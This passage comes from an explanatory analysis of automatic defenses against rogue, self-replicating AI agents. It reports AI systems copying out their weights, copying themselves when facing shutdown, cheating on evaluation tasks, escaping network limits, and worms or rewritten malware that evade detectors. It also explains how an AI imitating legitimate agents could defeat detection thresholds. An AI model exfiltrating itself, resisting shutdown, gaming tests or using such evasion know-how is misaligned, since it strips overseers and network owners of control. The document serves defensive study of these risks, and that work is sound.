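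The 6% is roughly what two Qwen models achieved when each copy also had to start the next attack itself. The middle column matters most for the defense because, as in the simulations of worm quarantine, an outbreak dies out if defenders remove each copy before it has made one other on average. At a success rate of 33%, defenders would have about three hours per copy. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intruder.

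The calculation assumes an endless supply of targets like those in the laboratory, but the real supply is much smaller. In the laboratory, the agents received the target's address in advance and nothing was defending it. Few web applications store a password for the server they run on, and most servers on the internet lack the powerful graphics processor (GPU) that a copy needs.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, with a worm that doesn't need a GPU on every computer it infects. Its copies on ordinary computers send their prompts to a model running on an infected GPU machine. The researchers ran the worm 15 times, for 7 days each, in an isolated network of 33 computers and devices that each had at least one known weakness. It spread to 20.4 of them on average.

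The worm needed about five days to reach half the network, whereas Slammer spread worldwide in minutes. It made hundreds of calls to the model for each target. A security team that noticed the worm on the first day would have had time to respond by hand. Guan and colleagues expect the spread to speed up as models and hardware improve.

Automatic isolation could still help with both kinds of copying, because both leave traces. The worm contacted its other copies through unusual ports, planted login keys and tried the same passwords on many machines. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, new model-serving programs, unusual GPU use and network scanning as signs of copying. All of these except the scanning are routine at companies that work with AI. A new model server on an accountant's workstation is suspicious, but a copy would need the kind of machine where new model servers are common.

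There is even less evidence to act on when an AI rents servers, because nobody breaks in. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) examines whether software agents, started once by a person, could survive and grow by renting servers and copying themselves onto them. The experiments run on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a marketplace for servers. To a real hosting company, such an agent would look like a paying customer. The company could check identities and payments, and only it could close the account, but closing the wrong one might take a small business offline.

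The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that AI models are improving at several of the skills needed for self-replication, but only in controlled, simplified environments. Air and colleagues add that the success rate AISI measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic and OpenAI stopped using replication as a formal trigger for stricter safeguards.

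### Valid credentials and legitimate agents

An intruder with a working password leaves the defense only behavior to judge, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. The rule for acting without waiting shows how distinctive that behavior has to be. With *C* for the cost of a wrong action, *L* for the cost of waiting and *b* for the base rate among alerts, software should act at once when

*R* > (*C* / *L*) × (1 − *b*) / *b*

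where *R* is how many times more often the observed behavior occurs in attacks than in harmless work. This follows from Bayes' rule. With 1 real attack in 10,000 alerts, the last factor is 9,999.

| Account | *C* | *L* | *R* must exceed about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that processes data | $200 | $20,000 | 100 |
| One of several administrators | $10,000 | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| The only administrator, by day | $400,000 | $100,000 | 40,000 |

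The dollar figures are invented, but they show how much imitation would help an attacker. A night of failed requests might be thousands of times more common in attacks than in the work of human employees, but only a few times more common than in the work of a company's own AI agents. An AI that copied those agents' habits would bring *R* close to 1, and no threshold could then separate its attacks from their work.

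Companies can give each agent its own account, with access only to what its task requires. An agent that only converts files has no reason to list the company's passwords, so a single attempt to do so is strong evidence that something is wrong. Suspending the agent would delay only one job.

### Misconduct inside the company that runs the AI

A developer has the right to stop its own AI and usually loses little by doing so, but recognizing misconduct is difficult. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* recounts that agents routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest test tasks. Automatic blocking can stop acts that cross a clear boundary, such as opening an outside connection. It can't catch a model that overstates its results or writes subtly faulty code, because no single action looks hostile.

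Copying out the model's weights does cross such a boundary. In a 2024 experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tried to take its own weights in 35–80% of trials after they trained it on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%, according to Air and colleagues. The opportunity was simulated, so no weights left the company.

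Since 2025 Anthropic has limited how much data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The limit applies whether or not anyone detects an attack. The largest model in Palisade's experiment is about 119 gigabytes, which a 1 Gbps connection can transfer in 16 minutes. With a cap of 1 gigabyte a day, the transfer would take 119 days. A false alarm only slows legitimate work, as with Williamson's connection limits against worms. The cap does not stop an escaped agent from downloading an open-weight model and running that instead.

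### Persuasion

A conversation contains nothing comparable to a malware signature. In an experiment that Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in 2025, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. The models were most persuasive when they packed their answers with factual claims, and the more persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. A filter would have to decide whether each claim was true, and many claims in persuasive answers are true.

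Persuasion also fails most of the other conditions. Opinions change slowly, so a few hours' delay in responding rarely matters. A platform may remove posts on its own service but has no authority over phone calls or private conversations. People who never see a wrongly removed post can't object to its removal. If an agent talks an employee into approving a payment, the defense has to be a rule about payments, such as requiring a second signature.

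Automatic filters can remove accounts that send the same message to thousands of people, because they can detect the sending pattern without evaluating the message's argument.

### What automatic blocking offers

Blocking an attack at the target does not depend on the attacker's motives. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* contrasts this approach with the older idea of keeping a dangerous AI in a "box". Targets that were defended well enough would also be safe from an obedient AI used by a criminal or a hostile state, and from models that anyone can download. But every target would need such defenses, and the six threats differ greatly in how much of their harm comes through channels a program could block.

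Agents also tend to be fast and noisy. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* describes criminals using language models to examine software updates, work out which flaw each one repairs and build an attack on it without human help. Google, which sells automatic defenses, says it is unfeasible to defend against such attacks at human speed. Speed is less of an advantage if the attacker makes many mistakes. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, more than half of the attempts to exploit a flaw failed. The network had no alarms, but each failure might have set one off if it had.

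Future worms may be less noisy. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have hidden theirs, and they warn that an attacker could use the same model to clean logs and imitate normal traffic. Their experiment had no antivirus or endpoint detection, so it doesn't show whether such defenses would have caught even the noisy version.

Automatic blocking gives people time to respond, but this helps only if they use it. The attackers at the educational institution still had working accounts three days after Defender first acted. Against an AI that copies itself, people would have to use the delay to find and remove the remaining copies before those copies made more.

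### Rehearsal, rewritten malware and provocation

An attacker can buy the same security product as the target and practice against it in private. In 2025 Kyle Avery, a researcher at the security company Outflank, trained a small open-weight model by rewarding it whenever its malware got past Microsoft Defender for Endpoint. By the end, about 8% of its attempts succeeded, and the training had cost around $1,500. At that rate, an attacker would need 12 or 13 attempts on average for one success. The chance of at least one success in 30 attempts is

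1 − 0.92^30 ≈ 92%

However, Prinos and Brush found that Defender's behavior can change within days, so the rehearsal's results can go out of date. A file that gets past the first check may also be detected by its behavior once it starts to act.

Language models can also disguise existing malware by rewriting it. In December 2024, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that a model had rewritten malicious web scripts into 10,000 variants, and that the company's own detector switched its classification from malicious to harmless 88% of the time. Retraining the detector on such variants restored part of its lost performance. In November 2025, Google described PROMPTFLUX, a program that used the company's Gemini model to rewrite its own code so that it would no longer match malware signatures. PROMPTFLUX was still experimental and could not yet break into systems.

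Guan and colleagues' worm generated a new attack for each target instead of carrying fixed ones. It read published advisories to exploit flaws that became public after its model's training had ended, and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. A signature for one of its attacks would not have matched the next, and patching one flaw would have closed only one of its routes.

The antivirus tests of March 2026 were more reassuring, but the laboratory can only test samples already collected, which would not include a variant made for a single victim. Scanners that watch what a program does are harder to evade with a new variant, since ransomware has to encrypt files however its code is written. If malware depends on a commercial model, the provider can also cut off its access. Google could disable the accounts that PROMPTFLUX used, but nobody could do that to a worm that ran its model on stolen machines.

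An attacker could also turn the defense against its owner, as Enriquez did in the SANS experiment. Even if the software could disable only a limited number of accounts, an attacker who knew the limit could use it up on decoys and then use an account the software could no longer disable. When the software reaches its limit, it should switch to a milder action, such as demanding a new login, and alert a person.

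### Suspending accounts, cutting connections and stopping runs

Companies can also act on the AI itself. An API key is a code that identifies a customer's program to the model's provider. A run is one session of training or testing.

| Response | What it stops | What it misses | Cost of a false alarm | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account or API key | Every agent that uses it to reach the provider's model | Models on the attacker's own or stolen machines | A customer's product stops working | The model's provider |
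| Cut a model's network access | New break-ins, downloads and copying out | Harm inside the closed environment, and routes nobody knew about | Tasks that need the internet fail | The company running the model |
| Stop a run | Everything its agents are doing there | Programs they have left on other machines | Lost computing time and delayed work | The company running the model |

Suspending accounts would work well against an agent that copied only its instructions and memory to new machines and kept using a commercial model over the internet. The provider could stop all the copies at once if it found the accounts they used. Guan and colleagues ran their model locally to show that such measures would not stop a worm like theirs.

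A provider's false alarm can affect many people who did nothing suspicious. If one company's software serves 50,000 users through a single key, the provider could cut off all of them because of one user's behavior. A monitor that wrongly suspended 1 in 10,000 accounts each day would cut off 100 customers daily at a provider with a million accounts.

Amazon's cloud service responds more mildly when customers accidentally publish their access keys. It blocks actions an intruder would probably want, such as starting new servers or creating users, while much of the customer's existing software keeps running. A model provider could likewise limit an account's request rate, or block its use of hacking-related functions, until a person reviewed the case.

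Cutting network access is most reliable when it is permanent, with a short list of permitted connections. Even then, an overlooked route can remain, like the package store through which OpenAI's agents escaped. A monitor that cuts the connection after an alarm has the same problem, since it can only close known routes.

Stopping a run costs mainly computing time. A training run on 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each uses $30,000 worth of computing an hour. If an AI that was really escaping would do $10 million of damage while staff decided, a one-hour pause would be worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape exceeded

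30,000 / 10,030,000 ≈ 0.3%

A company could therefore accept hundreds of false pauses for each real escape, as long as it saved its progress regularly. But its staff might lose patience with a monitor that interrupts their work every day and switch it off, as happened with the automatic deletion function at Target.

The AI may also react to being stopped. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an automated process periodically shuts down services to save resources, and testers watch whether an agent copies itself. In a 2025 study cited by Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves under operational pressure when they had access to a group of servers. An automatic stop should therefore run on systems the agents cannot reach and give them no warning.

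### Authority beyond one company

Once copies of a rogue AI are running on many companies' machines, no single owner can stop them all. Each victim may isolate its own servers, and a hosting company may close a customer's account. Anyone else who removed a copy from a stranger's computer would be doing what the Welchia worm did to the Blaster worm in 2003, and would probably be breaking the law in most countries.

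Governments could override some of these limits, but they would first have to know what they were facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The participants found that they needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. The new US program for private hacking operations has the same difficulty, and an AI that routed its traffic through hijacked machines would be harder to identify.

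Few options remain once local defenses fail. One of the global options Vermeer describes is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and the walls of a data center might protect much of the equipment inside. Other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for a first strike.

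Another option is to shut down the internet. Governments could force the largest network operators to withdraw the routes they announce to one another, or shut down the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system. The root servers are the easier target because nine of the 12 organizations that run them are based in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses instead. If operators withdrew their routes, the monitoring systems that protect the internet from mistakes would detect the anomaly and probably trigger an automatic rollback of the shutdown.

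The last option is a program that spreads like a worm and either uses up the computing power the rogue AI needs or finds and deletes the AI. Vermeer considers such tools highly speculative, but relatively more likely to work than the other two options. A program sent to delete the AI might be too slow or too restricted to succeed if it needed human permission for each step, and it might also escape control if it had as much freedom as the rogue AI.
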